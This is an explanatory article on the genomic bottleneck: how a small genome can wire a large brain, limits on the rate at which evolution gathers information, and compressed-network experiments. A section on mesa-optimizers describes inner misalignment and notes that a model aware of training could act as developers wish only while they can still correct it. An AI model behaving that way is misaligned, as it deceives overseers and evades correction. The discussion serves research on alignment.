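# The genomic bottleneck: whether a small genome favoured brains that learn and plan, and whether gradient descent faces a similar limit

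## The question and the ideas it rests on

The genomic bottleneck is the mismatch between the information an animal's genome can carry and the much larger amount needed to list every connection in a large brain. Biologists had long known of this mismatch before the neuroscientist Anthony Zador named it in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) and estimated that the human genome holds roughly a million times too little information. Some researchers further conclude that a genome too small to store behaviour item by item may have favoured brains that learn and plan. The question interests artificial intelligence researchers because training a neural network resembles evolution in some respects, so a pressure that shaped brains might also shape trained networks.

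Spider webs illustrate the difficulty. Orb-weaving spiders, which spin flat spiral webs, can build them as soon as they leave the egg sac, and practice seems to add little. In *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains*, Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes (2021) placed spiderlings of the species *Leucauge argyra*, some weighing about a tenth of a milligram, in cylinders 9 to 24 millimetres wide. They compared the resulting webs with those that adults had built in tight spaces. The spiderlings made the same adjustments as adults, such as spacing the sticky thread more closely and fixing more of the spokes straight to the wall, and made them no less precisely. Of the 17 features compared, only the area covered by the sticky spiral had a clearly different relationship with web size in the two groups.

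An animal's innate repertoire is the behaviour it can produce without learning, so the information behind that behaviour must be inherited. Spiders have small brains, and the millionfold figure applies to humans, but animals with large brains have innate repertoires too. Whales swim and monkeys fear snakes soon after birth. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) therefore ask how a comparatively simple genome can produce a complex circuit that already works.

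### Inheritance and development

The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Genome* defines a genome as the entire set of DNA instructions in a cell. DNA is a long chain of four types of chemical units, called nucleotides, whose order carries the information. Human DNA is divided into 23 pairs of chromosomes. DNA from the Beginning's *A genome is an entire set of genes* explains that a child gets one chromosome of each pair from each parent. Each parent therefore passes on half of its genome, with occasional copying errors. Parents do not pass on their memories this way. If a mother knows where fruit grows, that knowledge is stored in the connections in her brain, and her young must learn it from her or find the fruit themselves.

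Genomes and brains can be compared in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A nucleotide is one of four options, so it can carry at most two bits. Wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which and how strongly, also involves a long series of choices, because each connection has to reach one particular neuron among billions. The human shortfall is the difference between the bits in the genome and the bits needed to specify the wiring.

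Development can wire a brain without a master list of connections in the genome. New neurons form deep inside the embryonic brain and travel outward, most of them along supporting cells. Each neuron then grows an axon, the long fibre that carries its signals. According to BrainFacts, a public-education site on neuroscience, molecules near the axon's growing tip attract or repel it until it reaches its target. Animals reuse the same guidance molecules widely. Biologists first found one of them, the protein netrin, in a worm and later found that it also steers axons in the spinal cords of mammals. After birth, experience continues to change the connections.

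The genome is usually compared to a recipe, which gives steps that produce a result when someone carries them out, rather than a blueprint, which shows where every part goes. In The Transmitter's *The genome offers a recipe, not a blueprint, for the brain* (2026), the genes supply the rules and much of the rest comes from self-organization, order that arises from local interactions among cells. Kerstjens and Zador, in *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, turn the same idea into the engineering problem of writing a program that a single cell can run to build itself into a brain. The program has to fit into a genome and finish within the time that development allows. For a large brain, a program that stored each connection separately would not fit. This is now widely accepted, and *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), a paper on artificial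 networks that grow, takes it as a starting point.

### Three ways to find food

A small genome can produce competent behaviour in more than one way, which can be illustrated with an animal that eats fruit, an example Zador uses. The animal has a policy, the rule that maps its situation and history to its actions. Suppose it lives in a forest of 1,000 places and can leave each place in one of four directions.

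One possible policy is a lookup table, which stores a separate direction for each place, such as north at place 1 and east at place 2. At two bits per direction, the table takes 2,000 bits. It works perfectly in this forest but is useless in any other.

Another option is a compact innate rule. If fruit trees always grow near water, "walk downhill to the stream and follow the bank" will lead the animal to food in a forest of any size. Like the table, the rule would be innate, and it need not be rigid, as the spiderlings in their cylinders showed. Biologists can test whether such a behaviour is innate by having foster parents raise the young. Zador cites deer mice, whose species differ in the length and complexity of the burrows they dig. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

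The remaining route is to let the animal work out the answer. A learner changes its behaviour during its life by extracting information from experience. For example, it wanders, remembers where it found fruit and goes back. This does not require a large brain. Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues cite work in which a featherwing beetle, one of the smallest free-living insects, needed two trials to associate white or grey paper with food. A planner compares possible actions, or sequences of actions, before choosing one. For example, it weighs the distance and likely harvest of three groves before setting out. Computer scientists also call this search. Learning and planning often go together but are separate abilities, since a learner can repeat whatever worked last time without comparing options, and a planner could in principle use an inborn map and never add anything to it.

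Real animals mix these policies. Zador's fruit-eater has an innate tendency to look for trees and learns where the groves are.

One way to compare the policies is by their description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. Its ideal form is called Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line program can print the string, so it contains little information despite its length. A string from 10,000 tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes the description length by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is. No general procedure can compute the exact value, so researchers use the size of the best compressed version they can find, which may be larger than the true minimum.

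The lookup table for the forest needs a long description only if its entries follow no pattern. If every entry were "north", a one-line program could produce the whole table. Suppose the directions are arbitrary and the forest doubles in size. The table then grows from 2,000 bits to 4,000, while the downhill rule stays the same length. The learner's program also stays the same length, because the learner gets the positions of the groves from the forest itself, so the genome doesn't have to store them. Because of this saving, some researchers think a small genome favoured brains that learn and plan.

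The saving does not follow from the genomic bottleneck alone, because the bottleneck limits the description of the brain's wiring, not of its policy. When Zador writes that the genome of a tiny worm can encode a lookup table, he means a list of connections between neurons, not a list of responses to situations. Compact wiring rules might build a brain that learns, or one with a few fixed reflexes and no capacity to learn, so it takes a separate argument to get from short wiring rules to a learner or a planner.

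### Evolution as an outer loop

Two processes improve the fruit-eater, one inside the other. In the outer loop, which runs over many generations, animals whose genomes give them a better start at finding fruit leave more offspring, so those genomes become more common. This loop changes the genome, and its score is the number of offspring. The inner loop runs within a single life, where experience changes the connections of one brain. What the animal learned about its groves is lost when it dies, but its young inherit the genome that made it good at learning about them.

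Zador regards both loops, evolution and learning, as ways of extracting regularities from the world. Evolution draws on the lives of an enormous number of ancestors, while learning draws on only one life. Learning changes connections between neurons directly, whereas evolution can change them only through the genome. The loops also work together. In rats, some neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region, become active when the animal is in a particular place, and together these cells form a map. The ability to form a map is innate, since it appears the first time pups explore outside the nest, but the map's content is learned and changes with every new environment.

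In machine learning, the outer loop is usually training across many tasks and the inner loop is learning within one of them. The standard training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) in the direction that reduces its error. This corresponds only loosely to biology. Zador points out that an artificial network starts with far less built in than a newborn animal, so training has to provide what an animal gets from both evolution and lifetime learning.

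Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied the terms for cases where the inner process is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A base optimizer is an optimizer that searches among algorithms, as gradient descent does. If the algorithm it finds is also an optimizer, that algorithm is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they take as the opposite of "meta".

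A fruit-eating animal that walks downhill to the stream is a product of optimization but does no optimizing itself. One that compares three routes and picks the best is a mesa-optimizer. Animals that learn are harder to classify. An animal that keeps adjusting its habits to get more of some reward seems to fit the definition, because it is searching for a better policy, but storing the position of the last good tree is not enough to qualify.

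Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. To a first approximation, evolution selected them for spreading their genes, yet people plan towards aims of their own, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated, and that they offer the comparison only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that mesa-optimizers can exist. One case cannot show how often an outer loop produces a mesa-optimizer, or which feature of evolution was responsible.

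### Two questions

Zador's work can be read both ways on whether the limit on the genome favoured learners and planners. His 2019 paper argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that the bottleneck may act as a regularizer, a constraint that steers optimization towards simpler solutions. *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory article about his later work with Shuvaev, reports him wondering whether the small capacity of the genome is what makes humans so smart. But learning may have been favoured for a different reason. Groves stand in different places in different home ranges, so a fruit-eating animal would gain from learning their positions even if its genome had unlimited room. Crediting the bottleneck would require cases in which a larger genome could have stored the behaviour and a smaller one made learning the better solution. The limit is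 also less firm than the word "bottleneck" implies. According to NHGRI, the flower *Paris japonica* has a genome about 50 times the size of the human one, so an explanation based on a shortage of space must also explain why genomes did not simply grow.

Does gradient descent face a comparable limit? Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and observe that ordinary training has none, because gradient descent sets each weight directly. Other features of training might still favour networks with short descriptions. If they do, the evolution of brains gives some reason to expect learned optimizers in trained networks. If not, that expectation needs other grounds, such as the variety of tasks a network must handle.

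The answer matters for AI because a learned optimizer may pursue an objective other than the one it was trained on. Suppose the fruit-eater plans its routes to get the sweetest food it can. In the forest, sweet food is also nourishing, so selection does not favour an animal that seeks nourishment instead. Beside a sugar factory, the animal would plan just as skilfully, to its own harm. Hubinger and colleagues give a machine example in which an agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes, and every door in training is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score is the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would competently go to the wrong place.

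*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a recent review, extends the concern beyond agents that learn from reward to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word of a text. Training requires the learned objective to agree with the training objective only on the training data. Making them agree on other data is the problem of inner alignment. This is harder if a model has its own objective and understands that it is in training, because it could then behave as its developers wish while they can still change it.

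## How much information a genome holds and how much wiring needs

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. At two bits each, they can carry at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In estimating the human shortfall, Zador puts the limit at about a gigabyte, which he compares to an hour or so of streaming video.

He assumes the brain has 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) neurons, each with more than a thousand synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. That makes at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Listing the wiring means specifying which neuron is on the far side of each synapse. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) bits, or about 37, because each bit halves the number of candidates. At 37 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

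Zador reports a millionfold shortfall, but his inputs give about 617,000-fold (3.7 × 10¹⁵ divided by 6 × 10⁹). Shuvaev and colleagues count only the 10¹⁰ or so neurons of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and put the gap at between 100,000-fold and a millionfold. These inputs are all round numbers, so the difference between 600,000 and a million doesn't affect the argument.

The figure of 37 bits per synapse is also approximate. It leaves out the strength of each connection, which Zador thinks would add only a few bits, partly because synapses are too noisy for very precise strengths. Because a neuron's thousand targets can be listed in any order, a more compact code would need only about 28 bits per synapse, but the list would still be more than 400,000 times too long for the genome.

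### Four species compared

The same calculation gives a very different result for smaller animals. The table's last column shows the bits needed to list every synapse divided by the bits the genome can carry, so a number above 1 means the list does not fit in the genome.

| Animal | Genome (base pairs) | Genome capacity (bits) | Neurons | Synapses | Full list (bits) | List ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
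| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 100 million | 2 × 10⁸ | 302 | about 7,000 | 6 × 10⁴ | 0.0003 |
| Fruit fly | 140 million | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 139,255 (brain) | about 50 million | 8.5 × 10⁸ | 3 |
| Mouse | 2.7 billion | 5.4 × 10⁹ | about 70 million | at least 70 billion | 1.8 × 10¹² | at least 340 |
| Human | 3.2 billion | 6.4 × 10⁹ | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 570,000 |

The worm's figures come from Zador and from Shuvaev and colleagues. The fly's neuron and synapse counts come from the FlyWire project, which published a wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain in 2024. The human figures come from Khan and Venkatesan (2024), *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*. The mouse's synapse count assumes Zador's minimum of a thousand per neuron, but many mouse neurons have several thousand, so the real shortfall is probably larger.

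The worm's genome is more than large enough to specify its wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that a grid with one entry for every possible pair of the worm's 302 neurons would take only about 90,000 bits. The genome could hold more than 2,000 such grids. In an inbred strain, the wiring is also largely the same from one worm to the next, which fits the idea that the genome specifies it in detail.

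A fly's genome can hold roughly as much information as a list of its wiring would need, so whether the list would fit depends on what it includes. Many of the fly's synapses join the same pair of neurons. If each connected pair shared five synapses, a list of pairs would take about 170 million bits and would fit, with some space left for the connection strengths. But the same genome also has to build the rest of the fly, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether it could store the wiring connection by connection.

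In mammals, a list of the brain's connections clearly does not fit in the genome, and the gap grows with brain size. The human genome is only about a fifth longer than the mouse's, but the human list is up to 2,000 times longer. Humans don't seem to use more of their DNA either. According to the University of Oxford's *8.2% of our DNA is 'functional'*, every mammal has approximately the same amount of functional DNA, so the extra connections in a human brain did not come with a matching increase in genetic instructions.

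### How much of the genome is usable

The figure of 6 billion bits includes every nucleotide, but most of them probably don't matter. Sequences that code for proteins make up only about 1% of the genome. Much of the other functional DNA is regulatory, meaning it controls when and where genes are active. Biologists estimate the functional share by looking for purifying selection, the removal of harmful mutations. DNA under purifying selection changes more slowly over evolutionary time than DNA in which mutations make no difference.

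Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, used insertions and deletions in DNA to estimate that 8.2% of the human genome is constrained, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. Functional sequences come and go as species diverge, so comparing distant relatives misses some of them. The team therefore modelled how quickly shared functional sequence decays and extrapolated back to zero divergence. Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, used the genomes of 240 mammals. About 13% of human DNA appeared to be under some constraint, but only 3.5%, about 101 million bases, passed their strict threshold for single bases.

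The ENCODE project, a large survey of biochemical activity in the genome, gave a much higher figure of 80%. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it showed activity such as binding a regulatory protein, whether or not this made any difference to the organism. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) gives a range of 3% to 15% from evolutionary studies. The evolutionary estimates are the relevant ones here, because a base that can change without affecting the organism carries no instructions for building a brain.

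Some DNA may matter only for its length. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants* (2026) reports that selection removed most large insertions, deletions and rearrangements in wild worms, even those between genes. One possible reason is that a spacer between two regulatory sequences can tolerate changed letters but not a changed length. Such spacers would raise the functional fraction of the genome but add little information, because specifying a length takes only a few bits.

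A widely quoted estimate of how much of the functional part describes the brain comes from a chatroom conversation between the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky started with 750 megabytes and assumed that 90% of it was junk and that a tenth of the remainder held the algorithms for wiring neurons. That left 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits, for a brain of 100 trillion synapses. On this estimate, the list of connections is about 60 million times too long to fit, a ratio a hundred times larger than Zador's.

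The assumption that 90% of the genome is junk holds up well. At two bits per base, Rands and colleagues' estimate of functional DNA comes to 63 megabytes, and Sullivan and colleagues' two estimates come to 25 and 93, compared with Yudkowsky's 75. The assumption that a tenth of this concerns the brain has no comparable support. There may be no true value, since many genes serve both the brain and other organs. If half of the functional DNA helped to wire the brain, the figure would be nearly 40 megabytes. The estimate is best read as a range from a few megabytes to a few tens of megabytes, and even the upper end is far less than the wiring needs.

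Two bits per functional base is itself a generous estimate. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) note in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that other sequences could often do the same job. In coding DNA, for example, three nucleotides can carry 6 bits, but they only have to specify one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, which takes about 4.4 bits. Hledík and colleagues also note that this method could underestimate the total, because selection too weak to detect at any single base could still leave a lot of information spread over many bases.

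Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, raise a deeper objection to counting constrained bases. They use an extreme form of a standard model of evolution, in which every site in the genome alters the effect of every other site. A population starts with a random genome and accumulates beneficial mutations until no single change helps. With 5 million sites, this happens after about 17 mutations. A change at any site is then harmful, so counting constrained bases would attribute 10 million bits to selection, although almost all of the sequence is as random as it was at the start. Real genomes lie somewhere between this case and one in which sites act independently. So a large constrained fraction does not prove that selection has produced an equally large set of instructions.

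### How much of the wiring has to be specified

Zador's list also overstates what the genome must supply, because it describes one wiring when many others would also work. Suppose a fraction *f* of all possible wirings would work for the animal. Picking out one that works takes log₂(1/*f*) bits. This is one bit if half of all wirings work and the length of the whole list if only one does, but nobody knows *f* for any large brain.

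The human genome is far too small to specify each synapse separately. If every base described the brain, there would be one bit for about every 17,000 synapses. On Yudkowsky's estimate, there would be one for every 1.7 million. Letting each synapse connect to any of a thousand interchangeable neurons would save only 10 of the 37 bits needed to specify it. Almost all individual synapses must therefore result from shared rules, chance or experience.

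Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with about 98% accuracy. They then used a second network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to generate the weights of the first. This compressed the weights 322-fold, and the regenerated network still got 94% of the digits right without further training. At 1,038-fold compression, it got 79% right. When they shuffled the generated weights among the connections, accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights as well as their typical sizes.

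That result shows that a weight-by-weight list can overstate the information behind a skill several hundred times over, but not that a brain's wiring can be compressed by the factor needed. A 322-fold compression would leave the list for the human brain about 1,900 times too long for the whole genome, and recognising digits is far simpler than anything a newborn mammal has to do. No one has established how compression scales from such a network to a brain.

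### Whether a longer genome would help

Other species besides *Paris japonica* have genomes far longer than the human one. The marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as long, and genome size varies about a thousandfold among flowering plants. Across species, it has little relation to apparent complexity. Even a human genome as long as the lungfish's, with every base devoted to the brain, would be about 15,000 times too short to hold Zador's list. Extra DNA also begins as copied or meaningless sequence, so selection has to turn it into useful instructions and then protect them from mutation.

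Biologists have been trying to measure the speed of that process since the mid-twentieth century. In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960) and *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information by how improbable a genome would be if chance alone had produced it. Suppose one animal in a thousand carries a certain gene variant. By chance alone, the variant would eventually spread to the whole population about one time in a thousand. If selection guarantees this, it has added log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits.

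Selection of this kind has a cost, because animals with the inferior variant leave fewer offspring. J. B. S. Haldane had shown that the number of deaths needed to establish a variant does not depend on how strongly selection favours it, and, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts, Kimura recognised that this cost is exactly the information gained. His formula is

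H = Lₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ bits per generation,

where Lₑ is the fitness a population gives up while it replaces old variants with better ones. Kimura put Lₑ at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, he estimated, this adds up to about 10⁸ bits. That is 12.5 megabytes, and it covers improvements to the entire body.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring and the population stays the same size, only two of the N replace them. Choosing two from N can supply at most log₂(N/2) bits, so four offspring allow one bit per generation and sixteen allow three. Worden counts information in the organism's observable traits, so a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and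 brown. He estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since complex brains appeared. At his illustrative rate of a tenth of a bit per generation, the brain's design would contain at most about 10 million bits, a sixth of Yudkowsky's estimate.

The physicist David MacKay had reached a far higher limit in 1999. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Individuals differ by roughly √G good sites. If the less fit half dies in each generation, the average rises by about √G, and sexual reproduction reshuffles the sites so that the process can continue. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, this allows around 10,000 bits per generation. Worden considers it absurd to assume that fitness is additive, since a protein or an eye works only if many parts fit together.

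Hledík and colleagues explain much of the disagreement. They compare the outcomes that evolution would produce with selection and without it, and measure the difference between the two distributions in bits. If selection fixes n nucleotides exactly, the difference is 2n bits. They prove that the gain in one generation is at most

k × N × C,

where N is now the size of the population, k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and C measures how unequal the animals' chances of reproducing are. If only half of the population reproduces, with equal success, C is 1 bit. Older limits of about one bit per generation had left out the factor of N.

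A population reaches the higher rate only when selection on each variant is weak. Under strong selection, much of the difference in reproduction goes into spreading a variant quickly, and that speed adds no information once every animal carries the variant. Weak selection shifts the odds slightly at many sites, which takes very little difference in reproduction per bit. Worden's objection still has force for complex organs, but many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects. For a population of 10,000 with C at 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, information equal to a tenth of the human genome's capacity could accumulate in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

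The revised bound also weakens Worden's conclusion that the human brain's design differs from that of other primates by no more than a few percent. He argues that the human brain grew too recently, over about 2 million years, for a larger difference to evolve. That period covers perhaps 100,000 generations. At 600 bits per generation, selection could have added 60 million bits, as much as Yudkowsky allows for all of the brain's wiring. The true figure is surely much lower, but the revised bound does not rule out a larger difference.

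Mutation sets a further limit, because genetic information decays unless selection maintains it. On the traditional argument, each harmful mutation must eventually be removed by one death or failure to reproduce, so a species can maintain only about 1/μ functional sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, assumed one bit of selection per generation and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, and calculated a limit of 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. He then added a correction reporting that his own simulation had failed to reproduce this result, and that in a second version by Wei Dai, the sustainable information grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate.

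The formulas of Hledík and colleagues account for that discrepancy. Under strong selection, each unit of C maintains about ln 2/μ bits, close to the traditional figure. Under weak selection with sexual reproduction, it maintains up to

N / [μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits.

When Nμ is large, this becomes 1/(4μ²), the inverse square that Wei Dai had found. For a population of 10,000 and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the full formula gives about 10¹² bits, far more than the human genome could hold. In one simulation, 1,000 sites each moved just 0.088 bits away from chance, and together they kept 88 bits with very little selection.

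These results complicate the usual claim that mutation, not DNA length, limits what a genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues say that in typical populations genome size or some other factor may set a lower limit than their maintenance formula does, and they treat how much a real genome can maintain as an open problem. Interactions between genes make maintenance harder, as does the joint inheritance of neighbouring stretches of DNA. But at least 85% of the human genome shows no detectable selection, so length seems unlikely to be the limit, although some of that DNA may carry weakly selected information.

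Evolution could not have produced Zador's list even with unlimited DNA. At 600 bits per generation, the 100 million generations in Worden's estimate would supply 6 × 10¹⁰ bits, about 1/60,000 of what the list needs. A population a hundred times larger, selected just as efficiently throughout, would still supply only about 1/600.

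## How a small genome can build a large circuit

A genome cannot list every connection in a large brain, so most of the wiring has to come from shared rules. It is less obvious how much skill a short set of rules can encode. Researchers have studied this using artificial networks, such as the compressed digit recogniser, whose weights come from a much smaller set of numbers.

### Wiring rules

The simplest wiring rules depend only on distance. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a regular grid whether there are ten neurons or ten billion. Shuvaev and colleagues then add a condition: each neuron has one of two colours and connects only to nearest neighbours of the opposite colour. The longer rule takes a few more words to state and produces a more complex network.

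Real neurons have something like colours. Each type of neuron switches on its own combination of genes, and some of those genes produce proteins that sit on the cell's surface. An axon tends to connect to cells whose surface proteins fit its own, an idea that the neuroscientist Roger Sperry proposed in 1963. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, write the rule as a product of matrices:

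W = X O Xᵀ.

The matrix X has a row for each neuron and a column for each gene, and its entries show how strongly each neuron expresses each gene. The matrix O has an entry for each pair of genes, for how strongly their products promote or discourage a connection. Together, X and O determine the wiring, W. If O has a large entry for genes 1 and 2, every neuron that expresses gene 1 connects to every neuron that expresses gene 2. An earlier version of this model, in which every entry was 0 or 1, predicted rules for the electrical junctions between neurons in the worm *C. elegans*.

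A table of connection rules between types of neuron can be small. With 1,000 types, it would have a million entries, one for each ordered pair, and at 8 bits each it would take up one megabyte. That fits within even a low estimate of the genome's capacity to encode wiring. But the human brain would then have an average of about 86 million neurons per type, and the table does not specify which individual neurons should connect.

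A neuron's position can supply some of the wiring detail that the genome doesn't specify. Axons from the retina form an orderly map in the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain, because neurons in both places carry matching molecules in amounts that change gradually across the tissue. One pair of these gradients can guide many axons. Competition among axons then refines the map, as does spontaneous neural activity before the eyes open.

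A genome can also describe a small circuit once, and development can then repeat it. Many brain regions contain columns of neurons with similar wiring, so the instructions for one column work for all of them. Some structure needs even less instruction. In models of the visual cortex, a simple rule that adjusts connections according to use is enough to produce columns whose neurons respond to edges at the same angle.

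Neuroscientists test a proposed wiring rule by simulating the connections it would produce and comparing them with measured ones, as *Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* describes. Richter and Schneidman (2024) cite models of this type that could explain an abrupt change in how the worm's synapse count rises with its neuron count as it grows. An experiment cited by Lachi, Huang and colleagues in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* also gives direct evidence that development can produce working circuits without experience. Researchers blocked all neuronal activity in developing fish, and as soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw.

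Simple rules account well for regular structure, such as maps and repeated columns, but less well for specialised knowledge, such as a rat's innate fear of the smell of a fox. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore chose a task first, then used an optimizer to find compact rules that would produce a network able to do it.

### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

The algorithm uses the same two networks as the digit experiment. The large phenotype network performs the task and stands for the brain, and the small genomic network stands for the genome. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons in the phenotype network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair of neurons builds the whole phenotype network.

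In the digit-recognition experiment, each label has ten binary digits, so the genomic network has 20 inputs. Each digit can stand for the presence or absence of one molecular marker, which makes the genomic network a flexible version of the surface-protein rule. For the neurons that receive the image, five digits give a pixel's horizontal position and five its vertical position. These positions are written in Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by a single digit. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so adjacent positions can differ in every digit. In Gray code they are 0100 and 1100. Nearby pixels therefore have similar labels, which makes it easier for the genomic network to find rules that depend on position.

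The goal is a genome G that minimises

J = E₀(G) + λH(G).

E₀(G) is the error of the phenotype network as built by the genomic network, before any training on the task. H(G) is the information in the genome, and the researchers use the number of adjustable parameters in the genomic network as a stand-in for it. The constant λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a shorter genome. If λ were zero, the genomic network could grow large enough to memorise every weight. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues fix the size of the genomic network and minimise the error.

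Training alternates between the two networks. The phenotype network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task, using 10,000 of the 60,000 training images in the digit experiment. The genomic network then trains to predict the improved weights from the neurons' labels. It is too small to reproduce them exactly, so its predictions keep only the regular patterns in the weights. Those predictions become the phenotype network's weights at the start of the next round. The digit experiment ran for 500 rounds.

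Each round of compression resets the weights to a version that the genomic network can express, and the next bout of training has to improve on that version. Repeating this process favours networks that are both good at the task and easy to compress. If the researchers had instead trained a network fully and compressed it only once, training might have found weights with no short description.

A network with nine layers needed an extra step. An untrained genomic network produced phenotype networks whose neurons gave no output, so gradient descent could not train them. The researchers therefore blended the weights generated by the genomic network with ordinary trained weights. In round n, the trained weights had a share of e^(−n/20) and the genomic network supplied the rest, which was about 5% in the first round, 63% by the twentieth and more than 99% by the hundredth.

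The genome can stay small because neuron labels lengthen slowly as the brain grows. Telling N neurons apart takes log₂N binary digits, or about 37 for a human brain, as in Zador's calculation. Doubling the number of neurons adds one digit to each label and therefore two inputs to the genomic network. If the network's first hidden layer has 30 units, each doubling adds 60 weights, however large the brain already is.

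Some earlier compression methods scale much less well because they store a short set of numbers for every neuron, so the storage they need grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. Even one bit for each of 10¹¹ neurons would take more than 16 times the capacity of the human genome.

The log N figure is the minimum size at which the genomic network can distinguish every neuron, and a network that small may not be able to build a useful brain. The model also doesn't account for how the labels are produced, because a programmer assigns them. An embryo has to produce its markers through cell division and chemical gradients, and the genome has to encode the instructions for that too.

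### How much skill survived

The table compares the image-recognition networks before any training with uncompressed networks after full training. MNIST is the set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. Guessing would score 10% on either.

| Task | Weights in the full network | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained, uncompressed network |
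|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The photograph network was harder to compress than the digit network. At roughly 350-fold compression, the digit network had lost only 4 percentage points of accuracy and the photograph network had lost 33. The photograph network also had an advantage that the compression ratios don't count. Engineers had designed it as a convolutional network, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image and the same weights apply at every position, so the genomic networks only had to supply the weights.

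In the uncompressed digit network, the main patterns in the first layer of weights looked like templates for particular digits. In the compressed network, they looked more like Gabor filters, which are striped patches that detect edges at a given angle and resemble the patterns that neurons in the visual cortex respond to.

Shuvaev and colleagues then tested agents that learn from reward. In the video game BeamRider, where the player shoots down enemy ships, a phenotype network with 3.3 million weights chose among nine actions from an image of the screen. Before training, it performed nearly as well as a trained network at up to about 3,500-fold compression, which leaves a genome of fewer than a thousand numbers. Results were similar in another game, SpaceInvaders. These ratios are impressive, but the trained network's performance may have been easy to match, since several hundred episodes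 of ordinary training had only about doubled the BeamRider score.

In the remaining task, HalfCheetah, a network of only 6,092 weights controls a simulated two-legged animal that must run forward as fast as possible. Without compression, the animal often learned odd ways of moving, such as tumbling along on its head or flipping over and sliding on its back, that earned about as much reward as running. Networks that started from a 4.9-fold compressed genome ran normally from the first episode, and the researchers saw no tumbling or flipping.

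They then raised gravity by 50%. Both kinds of network did badly at first. The compressed ones recovered within several hundred episodes, but the uncompressed ones took much longer because they first had to unlearn their odd gaits. The researchers conclude that compression discouraged solutions that exploit quirks of one environment. This is the paper's clearest example of compression helping an agent adapt, though the network was very small and only mildly compressed.

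### A better start without faster learning

The networks in the table could also continue training after the genomic network had built them. Shuvaev and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 with networks that started from random weights. The compressed networks started at a higher score, which saved some training, but they learned no faster from there. A network that started at 76% improved along the same curve as a randomly initialised network that had already reached 76%.

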